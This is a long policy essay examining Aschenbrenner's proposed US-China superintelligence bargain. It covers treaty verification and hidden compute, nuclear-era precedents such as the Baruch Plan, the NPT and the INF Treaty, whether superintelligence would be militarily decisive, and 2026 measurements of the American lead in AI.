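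### Could a country train AI in secret?

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the country that breaks the treaty begins its crash programme in secret, so the breakout argument depends partly on how much a country can hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: watching the chips inspectors know about, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain manageable, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips and inspectors can, as a last resort, have a declared data centre switched off. Finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail.

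Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's computing power in H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Satellites can reliably spot a site equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, because it draws some 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment at a site with a tenth of that computing power looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's. If a country conceals its sites, they can't rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

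The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. They can also draw on spies, whistleblowers, interviews and analysis of power grids, all listed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A country might also try to hide data centres under the sea, but according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could do this on the scale needed to train the most advanced systems.

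A hidden site of 10,000 chips could easily break a treaty. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban any training that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and a site that size, running at 40% of its top speed, would reach that limit in about three days. It would take about six months to match the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-5. That would be a serious violation, but GPT-5, released in 2025, is not superintelligence. To build a much more capable model, a cheat would need many more chips or much better algorithms.

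Barnett collects estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low end, four years would cut it by a factor of about 80. He therefore thinks a ban that lasted more than a few months would have to restrict research as well as chips. Inspectors might interview AI researchers regularly. Few people can advance the most capable systems, so a government might have trouble moving these researchers into a secret programme unnoticed.

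Cheats could also train without large sites. Training normally takes place in one data centre because the chips constantly exchange data, but newer methods need far less communication. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training across many sites, each too small to require registration, and found that it could exceed every proposed limit. The largest simulated runs go well beyond anything researchers have published, so their exact cost and quality are uncertain. Rahman expects that a register of chips, combined with whistleblowers, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work, could make such training detectable again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also warns that physical searches would struggle to find well-hidden or dispersed sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that the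 most advanced training happens in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile".

Katzke and Futerman allowed for this in a 2024 footnote, writing that distributed training or much better algorithms would make control harder. Both have advanced since. Their claim that a secret project would be very hard to hide is still plausible if the project needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but weaker if it needs fewer. Barnett and Rahman have no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulty of enforcing a ban, since both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where colleagues have proposed banning the development of superintelligence. They still think governments could enforce a ban if they acted soon.

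They see urgency because checking whether anyone is training a new system is much easier than checking how people use an existing one. Barnett notes that a system that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Its weights may fit on a portable hard drive, and a country that had deleted every copy couldn't prove it. The problem is worst once AI can do AI research. A hidden site of 100,000 chips could run a few hundred thousand automated researchers, based on the ratio of researchers to chips in Aschenbrenner's forecast. They would still be short of computing power for experiments, but interviewing human scientists would no longer reveal much about a country's progress.

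The breakout argument is therefore much stronger after someone has built an automated AI researcher than before. An agreement signed earlier would still depend on difficult inspections and on governments that fear superintelligence more than they want it. But a country that cheated would first have to run a large training programme, and the other side would have a fair chance of noticing. Aschenbrenner's offer to China would come after the automated researcher exists, when inspection is least reliable, and he would have to rely on American military superiority to enforce it.

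## Does the history of nuclear weapons support the sequence?

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that American superiority can produce a lasting agreement is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States, backed by its military power, offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime, which he calls "the only path that's been shown to work" in Situational Awareness. American power has helped to sustain that regime. But when the United States had the kind of lead over the Soviet Union that he wants over China, it offered the Soviets a deal and they refused.

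### The Baruch Plan

Only the United States had atomic bombs between July 1945 and August 1949. The monopoly gave it less influence than its leaders had hoped. When the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, had earlier taken a hard line. He accepted a more cooperative policy after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

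A State Department committee then worked out a plan with the help of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The committee thought inspections alone would never be enough. It wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, so that any such plant run by a government would be an obvious violation. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement broke down.

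President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for swift and certain punishment of violators, which no country should be able to veto. The authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would wait until the controls were working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and shared its knowledge. Baruch explained that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it", but until the last stage the Soviet Union would have had only America's word that it would disarm.

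Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the great powers would keep their vetoes. Washington would have had to disarm first and trust Moscow.

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, thought the Soviets had good reason to object to the order of steps in Baruch's plan. He said their only bargaining advantages were that the Americans didn't know how far Soviet atomic science had got or how much uranium and thorium the country had. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The United States could also have used inspections to locate Soviet plants for bombing. In December 1946 the UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none,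 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented its adoption.

Fairer terms probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after one of his delegation's scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Holloway cautions that Stalin may not have thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up his.

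Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail, and they warn against drawing much from a single case. The episode doesn't prove that a rival will always refuse an offer from a country with a monopoly. But Aschenbrenner expects China to accept because it will know it has no other option, whereas Stalin believed he had the option of catching up, and he did catch up. Zaidi and Dafoe think one of the few changes that might have produced an agreement is a Soviet Union willing to settle for junior status, and Aschenbrenner's offer requires the same willingness from China.

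### Was the monopoly too weak to be a fair test?

Aschenbrenner could reply that the United States had not really won in 1946. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. American planners knew so little about the Soviet atomic programme that they struggled to choose targets. In a war, the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year.

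Several American generals nevertheless favoured a preventive war, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum in which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would bomb its atomic plants. Truman tried neither. The public was tired of war, and many officials thought they had plenty of time before the Soviets built a bomb. American planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, doubted that the Soviets could get enough high-grade uranium. Their bomb test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners, although two of the government's science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

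A lead in superintelligence might be much more decisive than the American lead in nuclear weapons was. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. Stalin could offset a few dozen American bombs with a huge army, and later with a fairly small arsenal of his own. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, as Aschenbrenner believes, China would have no comparable way to offset an American lead, and might accept the kind of terms that Stalin rejected.

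This is a good reason not to treat the Baruch Plan as a forecast. But it also weakens Aschenbrenner's appeal to history, because the more a lead in superintelligence differs from the atomic monopoly, the less evidence nuclear history provides that his plan would work. No country has ever made an offer like his from the position he describes. Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences, some of which would make a regime harder to build. Private companies are developing AI, it is already in use across the economy, and it is harder than nuclear technology to monitor from outside.

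### Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the NPT

The regime that Aschenbrenner admires began after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower said that the monopoly had "ceased to exist several years ago" and that nuclear knowledge would eventually spread to other countries, possibly all of them. He proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, each give some of their uranium and fissile material (which fuels reactors and bombs) to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, farming and medicine.

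Eisenhower did not ask the Soviet Union to give up its bombs, or even ask the countries receiving help to promise not to build any. He considered it a great virtue that the plan could start without worldwide inspection. The shared bank of nuclear material never came about, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Nuclear Power Bargain*, but the agency began work in 1957 as the IAEA.

The United States negotiated with the Soviet Union about the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) before opening the talks to more countries, as the National Security Archive's *History of IAEA Negotiations* shows. The Soviets were sceptical at first. Holloway (2016), in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, finds that they joined because they wanted political influence and scientific contacts, and didn't want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear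 technology worldwide. They also supported India and other developing countries that opposed *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting meant to catch anyone diverting nuclear material to weapons. The early safeguards were weak, and Brennan (2025), in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Dominance*, credits the later ones to work with adversaries as well as allies.

The bargain in its present form dates from the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968. By then France and China had tested bombs, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers. Nephew and Bowen (2025), in *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age*, describe the main exchange:

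| Article | Who makes the promise | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| I | States with nuclear weapons | Not to give the weapons to others or help others get them |
| II | States without them | Not to acquire them |
| III | States without them | To accept IAEA safeguards on their civilian nuclear work |
| IV | All members | To cooperate on peaceful nuclear technology |
| VI | All members | To pursue nuclear disarmament |

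The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and it did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to give up any warheads. The two countries worked out most of the text between them and submitted identical drafts in August 1967. Moscow particularly wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany, and Washington dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several member countries.

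The NPT is therefore a reasonable model for the general offer Aschenbrenner would make to most of the world, but a poor one for his offer to China. The superpowers built the regime together to restrain third countries, once each had accepted that the other would keep the bomb. If the United States and China followed that example, both would have superintelligence and jointly keep it from everyone else. Aschenbrenner wants only the American side to have it, which is closer to the Baruch Plan without the promise to hand control to an international body. His general offer also leaves out any equivalent of Article VI, in which the nuclear powers had to promise to try to disarm, though they have done much less than other members hoped.

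Aschenbrenner's claim that this sequence is the *only* path shown to work is also too strong. The superpowers signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in Moscow in May 1972, when each had a large arsenal. Even he accepts that the arms control of the 1980s was stable.

### How China got the bomb and joined the treaty

In the early 1960s the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, a far larger lead than the United States had ever had over the Soviet Union. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) to show that officials in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear sites through sabotage, air strikes or a raid by commandos from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether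 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

A State Department study then argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike but were still willing to discuss joint action with Moscow. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

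This case doesn't test Aschenbrenner's offer, because the United States didn't recognise the government in Beijing and offered it nothing for stopping. It does show that a country can have overwhelming superiority and still decide that the consequences of using it would be too serious. American superiority may also have encouraged the Chinese programme. Mao approved it in January 1955, during a crisis over islands near Taiwan and after American nuclear threats in the Korean War.

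Beijing denounced the NPT as a way for the superpowers to preserve their monopoly, and didn't join until 1992. Because it had tested a bomb before 1967, it joined as a recognised nuclear power and kept its arsenal. Chinese leaders who look at this history may conclude that a country does better to refuse the early terms and return to negotiate once it has the weapon.

### What American power did achieve

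In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Today nine do. Nephew and Bowen think that Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the NPT deserve some of the credit, and they point out that no country has developed a nuclear weapon while a member of the treaty. But North Korea produced plutonium while it was a member and tested a bomb three years after announcing its withdrawal in 2003.

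American protection and pressure also stopped several programmes. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. It cancelled the purchase in 1976 after the United States warned that it would endanger their alliance. The United States stopped Taiwan's weapons work in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that these visible cases understate the effect of American pressure, because countries that depended on the United States and expected sanctions often never started a programme. Sanctions therefore fell mostly on the stubborn ones.

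This is the best historical evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim that American power can support a nonproliferation regime, but it mostly concerns countries that relied on the United States for protection or trade and had a lot to lose by defying it. China has no American security guarantee to lose. The method has also failed with American partners, as Israel and Pakistan both built bombs. It also depends on other countries believing American promises, and Great Decisions (2026), an American guide to foreign policy, warns that recent changes in US policy could set off a new round of proliferation.

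The offer of peaceful nuclear technology has also become less persuasive. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up *enrichment* and *reprocessing*, which can produce material for bombs, in return for American nuclear cooperation. Diplomats called this the "gold standard", but Nephew and Bowen report that only Taiwan has since accepted similar terms. The United States has built few reactors at home since the 1970s, and Russia and China offer foreign buyers easier financing with fewer conditions. Aschenbrenner's general offer would have the same weakness if countries could get AI nearly as good from someone else.

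### Did peaceful help spread the bomb?

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water on the same understanding. India, which had never joined the NPT, called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate limits on sensitive exports.

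The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann thinks India was part of a wider pattern. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009) he analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. He argues that this help trains scientists and provides equipment, which makes a weapons programme cheaper and more tempting when a government later feels unsafe.

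Other scholars dispute how much of this the civilian help caused. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor first, so some of the correlation may run the other way. Matthew Kroenig, who debated the findings with Fuhrmann in 2010, considers *sensitive* assistance more important, such as help with bomb designs or with enrichment and reprocessing plants. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. The technology makes a bomb easier to build, but the programme also attracts attention and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Both could be partly right, since Miller studied countries with power programmes and Fuhrmann studied agreements to provide help. The risk seems to depend heavily on which technology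 a country receives and how closely others can monitor it.

Governments are still arguing over where to draw that line. The Trump administration sent Congress a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia on 24 August 2026. Before then, an interview republished in nuclear-news' *No "Gold Standard," No Israel Clause* (2026) warned that the deal, as officials had described it, would give the Saudis a path to making nuclear fuel, while the United States and Israel were bombing Iranian sites to stop the same activity. The Energy Department said there would be no enrichment unless a two-year study found it economical and safe. Nephew (2026), writing after the text was released, judged the agreement more favourably in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*.

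Safe and dangerous uses may be harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A nuclear exporter can sell a reactor without selling an enrichment plant, but an AI system good enough to discover new medicines may also help design weapons or better AI. The United States could reduce the danger by keeping the systems in its own data centres and letting other countries use them remotely. It could then monitor their use and cut off anyone who broke the rules. China would probably value the benefits much less if Washington could take them away at any time.

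### Negotiation from strength

Aschenbrenner's sequence also resembles a Cold War doctrine that didn't depend on a nuclear monopoly. In February 1950, six months after the Soviet test, Secretary of State Dean Acheson argued that agreements with Moscow were useful only when they recorded existing facts. He concluded that the West had to create "situations of strength" before it could usefully bargain. Like Aschenbrenner, he expected a determined rival to respect a promise only if the balance of power left it little choice.

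In *Negotiation from Strength* (1962), the Australian scholar Coral Bell argued that the moment at which the West would be strong enough to negotiate kept receding. This can happen because a government whose lead is growing can expect better terms next year, so it waits. If the lead then shrinks, it feels too weak to bargain and sets out to rebuild its strength. In March 1952, for example, Stalin proposed a reunified, neutral Germany. The Western powers did not explore the offer far, because they wanted to bring West Germany into their alliance first. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant it. Supporters of the doctrine can fairly count Germany's reunification on Western terms in 1990 as a success, though it came 38 years after Stalin's offer.

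Aschenbrenner says when to make the offer, and he expects AI to advance so fast that there would be little time for delay. But Bell's objection still applies. If American superiority were growing every month, officials could always argue for waiting another month, and nothing in his plan would force them to make the offer.

Supporters of negotiation from strength often point to the missile negotiations of the 1980s. The Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In its dual-track decision of December 1979, NATO agreed to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and meanwhile offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up these missiles entirely. The Soviets refused, and walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983. Four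 years later the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Supporters say that Moscow accepted in 1987 what it had rejected in 1981 because NATO had gone ahead with the deployment. Critics give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to end the arms race so that he could reform the Soviet economy. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also restrict Reagan's planned missile defences, which removed the main obstacle. The two explanations are compatible, because the American missiles gave Gorbachev more to gain from a treaty, but they might have stayed in Europe for many more years if he had not come to power.

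Even if the deployment deserves most of the credit, the INF Treaty supports a different sequence from Aschenbrenner's. NATO offered to negotiate the same day it announced the missiles, almost four years before the first ones arrived. When the Soviets accepted a deal, they had not lost the nuclear arms race. They still had thousands of other nuclear weapons to protect themselves if the Americans broke it.

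## Can the United States gain a lead large enough to force a deal?

Aschenbrenner expects China to accept his terms because, unlike the Soviet Union in 1987, it will have nothing in reserve that can protect it. For that to be true, a lead in superintelligence must give such a large military advantage that even a nuclear power can't hold out against it, and the United States must gain a lead of about two years and keep it. Nobody can test the claim about military advantage yet, but the size of the lead is easier to check, and in 2026 evaluators measured it in months.

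### Would superintelligence be decisive?

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is his comparison with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, although attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as dug-in defenders. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000 tanks and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi soldiers died. In Situational Awareness he stresses that the winning technology was ordinary: guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

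In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) disputes this reading of the war. He argues that the losses were so lopsided because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly, and the coalition's technology made the consequences of those mistakes severe. A more skilful army with the same equipment would have done the coalition much more damage. If Biddle is right, the Gulf War is weak evidence of what a technological lead does to a competent opponent.

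The Gulf War also tested, on a small scale, the hardest thing Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do. China carries many of its nuclear missiles on trucks, and Iraq fired Scud missiles from trucks. The coalition controlled the sky and made nearly 1,500 strikes on Scud-related targets, yet the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found no solid proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers.

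Sensors have improved greatly since then. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that accurate weapons and better surveillance have made nuclear arsenals much more vulnerable than they were in the Cold War. An Australian study of submarines, *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), concluded that the oceans would probably become transparent to sensors by the 2050s, and AI might make that happen sooner. But AI can also help the side that is hiding. Edward Geist, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that it could make deception easier and so increase uncertainty in war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, doubt that AI will end deterrence, because an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile missiles and silos almost simultaneously and be nearly certain of success beforehand.

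China has roughly 600 warheads, so an attack that destroyed 99% of them would leave about six for missile defences to stop, each able to destroy much of a city. Aschenbrenner points to April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of some 300 Iranian missiles. But about half of what Iran launched was slow drones, and an intercontinental warhead arrives much faster than anything Iran fired. He could fairly reply that a superintelligence might find a method nobody has thought of, which makes his claim hard to refute. Still, an American president who acted on it would be risking several cities on a weapon untested against a real nuclear force.

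The value of a lead also depends on how fast it turns into military power. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of Power*, compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything that armed forces do, because people first had to invent applications, train engineers and rebuild factories. The militaries that gained most could draw on a broad civilian industry that already used electricity well. If AI follows the same course, a country that built the best system a year or two before its rivals would gain fairly little military power from it in that time.

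Many of the roughly 80 officials and experts who met at the US Capitol in September 2025 held similar views, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). China's "AI Plus" strategy focuses on using AI in existing industries such as manufacturing and health care. Participants warned that a country with cheap, good-enough AI throughout its economy might do better than the country with the best model.

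Aschenbrenner would probably answer that a superintelligence, unlike electricity, could help put itself to use. It could do the engineers' work, design the applications and eventually run the robots, and he thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. This answer is strong for work done on a computer but weaker for factories, which take time to build whoever designs them. China also starts with more factories. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

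*Situational Awareness* also describes a quicker route, in which a lead of only months is decisive because the first superintelligences can hack a rival's forces and shut them down. Hacking needs no factories, so this is the most plausible way for a short lead to matter. But the United States couldn't be sure it had disabled China's missiles until China tried to launch them.

Some security scholars reject the premise. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, which the past year's progress has made very hard to defend. He argues more convincingly that AI can improve how armies observe and strike, but that people will still have to judge what they want and what they will risk for it, because war is a form of bargaining between people who are prepared to kill and die. However capable the American systems were, China's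 leaders would still decide how much destruction to accept before submitting.

A lead of several years could well be decisive, because it would give the United States time to build new weapons in large numbers. A lead of a few months probably wouldn't be enough unless hacking turns out to be far more powerful and reliable than it has been so far.

### How large is the lead?

The most careful public measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine sets of problems in cyber security, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It analysed the results roughly as an examiner would compare students who had sat different papers. Each model has an ability *θ*, each problem has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance *p* that the model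 solves the problem is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI used the scores of 35 models to estimate each model's ability and the difficulty of the tasks. By that estimate, the American model closest in ability to V4 Pro was OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

CAISI also scores models' ability on a points scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a problem. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solved half the problems at some level of difficulty, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of them.

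The Chinese company Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.2, that June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put it level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at cyber security. It found that the best *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders in 2025 and had since moved closer (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American.

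| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber security |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber security only | 4 to 7 months |

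The open-weight figure measures China's position indirectly, though the best open-weight models are Chinese. None of these gaps is close to the two years Aschenbrenner wants. The widest that Epoch AI found is 14 months.

In July 2026 some observers thought the US lead had vanished. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had released Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models in a test of building websites (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published.

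K3 did much worse when the British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking ability. In attacks on 41 known flaws in software that runs the Chrome browser, the leading American models gained full control in about 20 cases and K3 in none, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading American models to between 28 and 29. The gap in hacking is wider than the general one, and it matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument because hacking is his quickest route to a decisive advantage.

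### Why public comparisons mislead

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the American leaders, while CAISI estimated eight months. There is good reason to prefer CAISI's estimate, because companies choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have seen. On a public mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's secret software test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

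The mathematics scores also show why a gap in percentage points can look small whatever the difference in ability, since scores bunch together once every good model gets nearly everything right. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the American advantage at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. These percentages don't show how many months ahead the United States is.

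The gap also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day a Chinese company releases a new model and grows until the next release, so headlines about a release tend to describe the gap at its narrowest.

American companies have better models than the ones they sell. A commenter on *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post, pointed out that the best internal model is what counts in a race to automate AI research. The gap between internal and public models may have grown since April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the Trump administration so much that it began to restrict who could use the most capable systems. But the internal models would have to be 16 to 18 months ahead of the public ones to turn a public US lead of six to eight months into two years, which is hard to believe when the companies are competing fiercely for customers.

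Aschenbrenner's better reply is that a lead of the same length will matter more later. If AI research speeds up tenfold, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old rate. The United States might then be overwhelmingly ahead even though China reached each stage only six months later. But caution could delay the United States by at most six months in total before China caught up, and Aschenbrenner wanted a lead that would remain after a six-month pause.

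### Chips, power and export controls

In 2024 Aschenbrenner didn't expect chips to hold China back for long. China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's version gave a half to a third as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's. He thought electricity would be a tighter limit than chips, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire United States has. But he called the number of chips China could make a critical open question.

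Quantity has turned out to be a serious problem for China. In *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, ChinaTalk founder Jordan Schneider told Mallaby in July 2026 that he estimated the rest of the world had 10 to 13 times as much AI computing power as China. He expects the ratio to last five years, because anyone can count the chip factories and the machines inside them.

This large advantage has given the United States a lead of only about half a year, partly because training a model takes far less computing power than serving it to hundreds of millions of people. The advantage would matter much more in an intelligence explosion, when chips replace research staff. A country with ten times the chips could run ten times as many automated researchers and ten times as many of the experiments that Aschenbrenner considers the main bottleneck. This is the best reason to think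 the lead could widen at the point when his plan depends on it.

The American government has meanwhile weakened the export controls that help protect this advantage. It began restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and Aschenbrenner praised the policy and wanted more restrictions. But in May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a rule that would have limited chip exports worldwide, and in December it announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the government received 25% of the revenue. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* counts this reversal among his clearest misses. Supporters of such sales say they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. That may be true over a decade, but each chip sold reduces the American advantage now, and Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the next few years.

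*Situational Awareness* also warned against building the large computing clusters in dictatorships. In November 2025 the administration approved the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's best chips to companities in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Electricity is part of the Gulf's appeal. American data centres struggle to get enough of it, as the paper predicted, and buyers of large gas turbines have had to wait up to six years.

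Smugglers get more chips past the controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is a small part of the world's supply, but if all of them were H100s in one place, they could perform as much computation as went into GPT-5 in about two weeks. Smuggling therefore does a lot to keep a few Chinese companies near the front, even though it does little to close the overall gap in computing power.

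### Theft and distillation

Aschenbrenner worried mostly about Chinese spies. Much of the argument since then has been about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. To do this, the company needs only accounts that let it question the stronger model.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Two months later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

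It is unclear how much distillation has narrowed the gap. In a November Reuters article, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has a motive to play down Chinese skill, and the other two have a motive to play it up. American companies also distil one another's models, as Mallaby pointed out to Schneider.

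The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's poor hacking results are consistent with heavy distillation. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their models' answers would have few examples of hacking to learn from.

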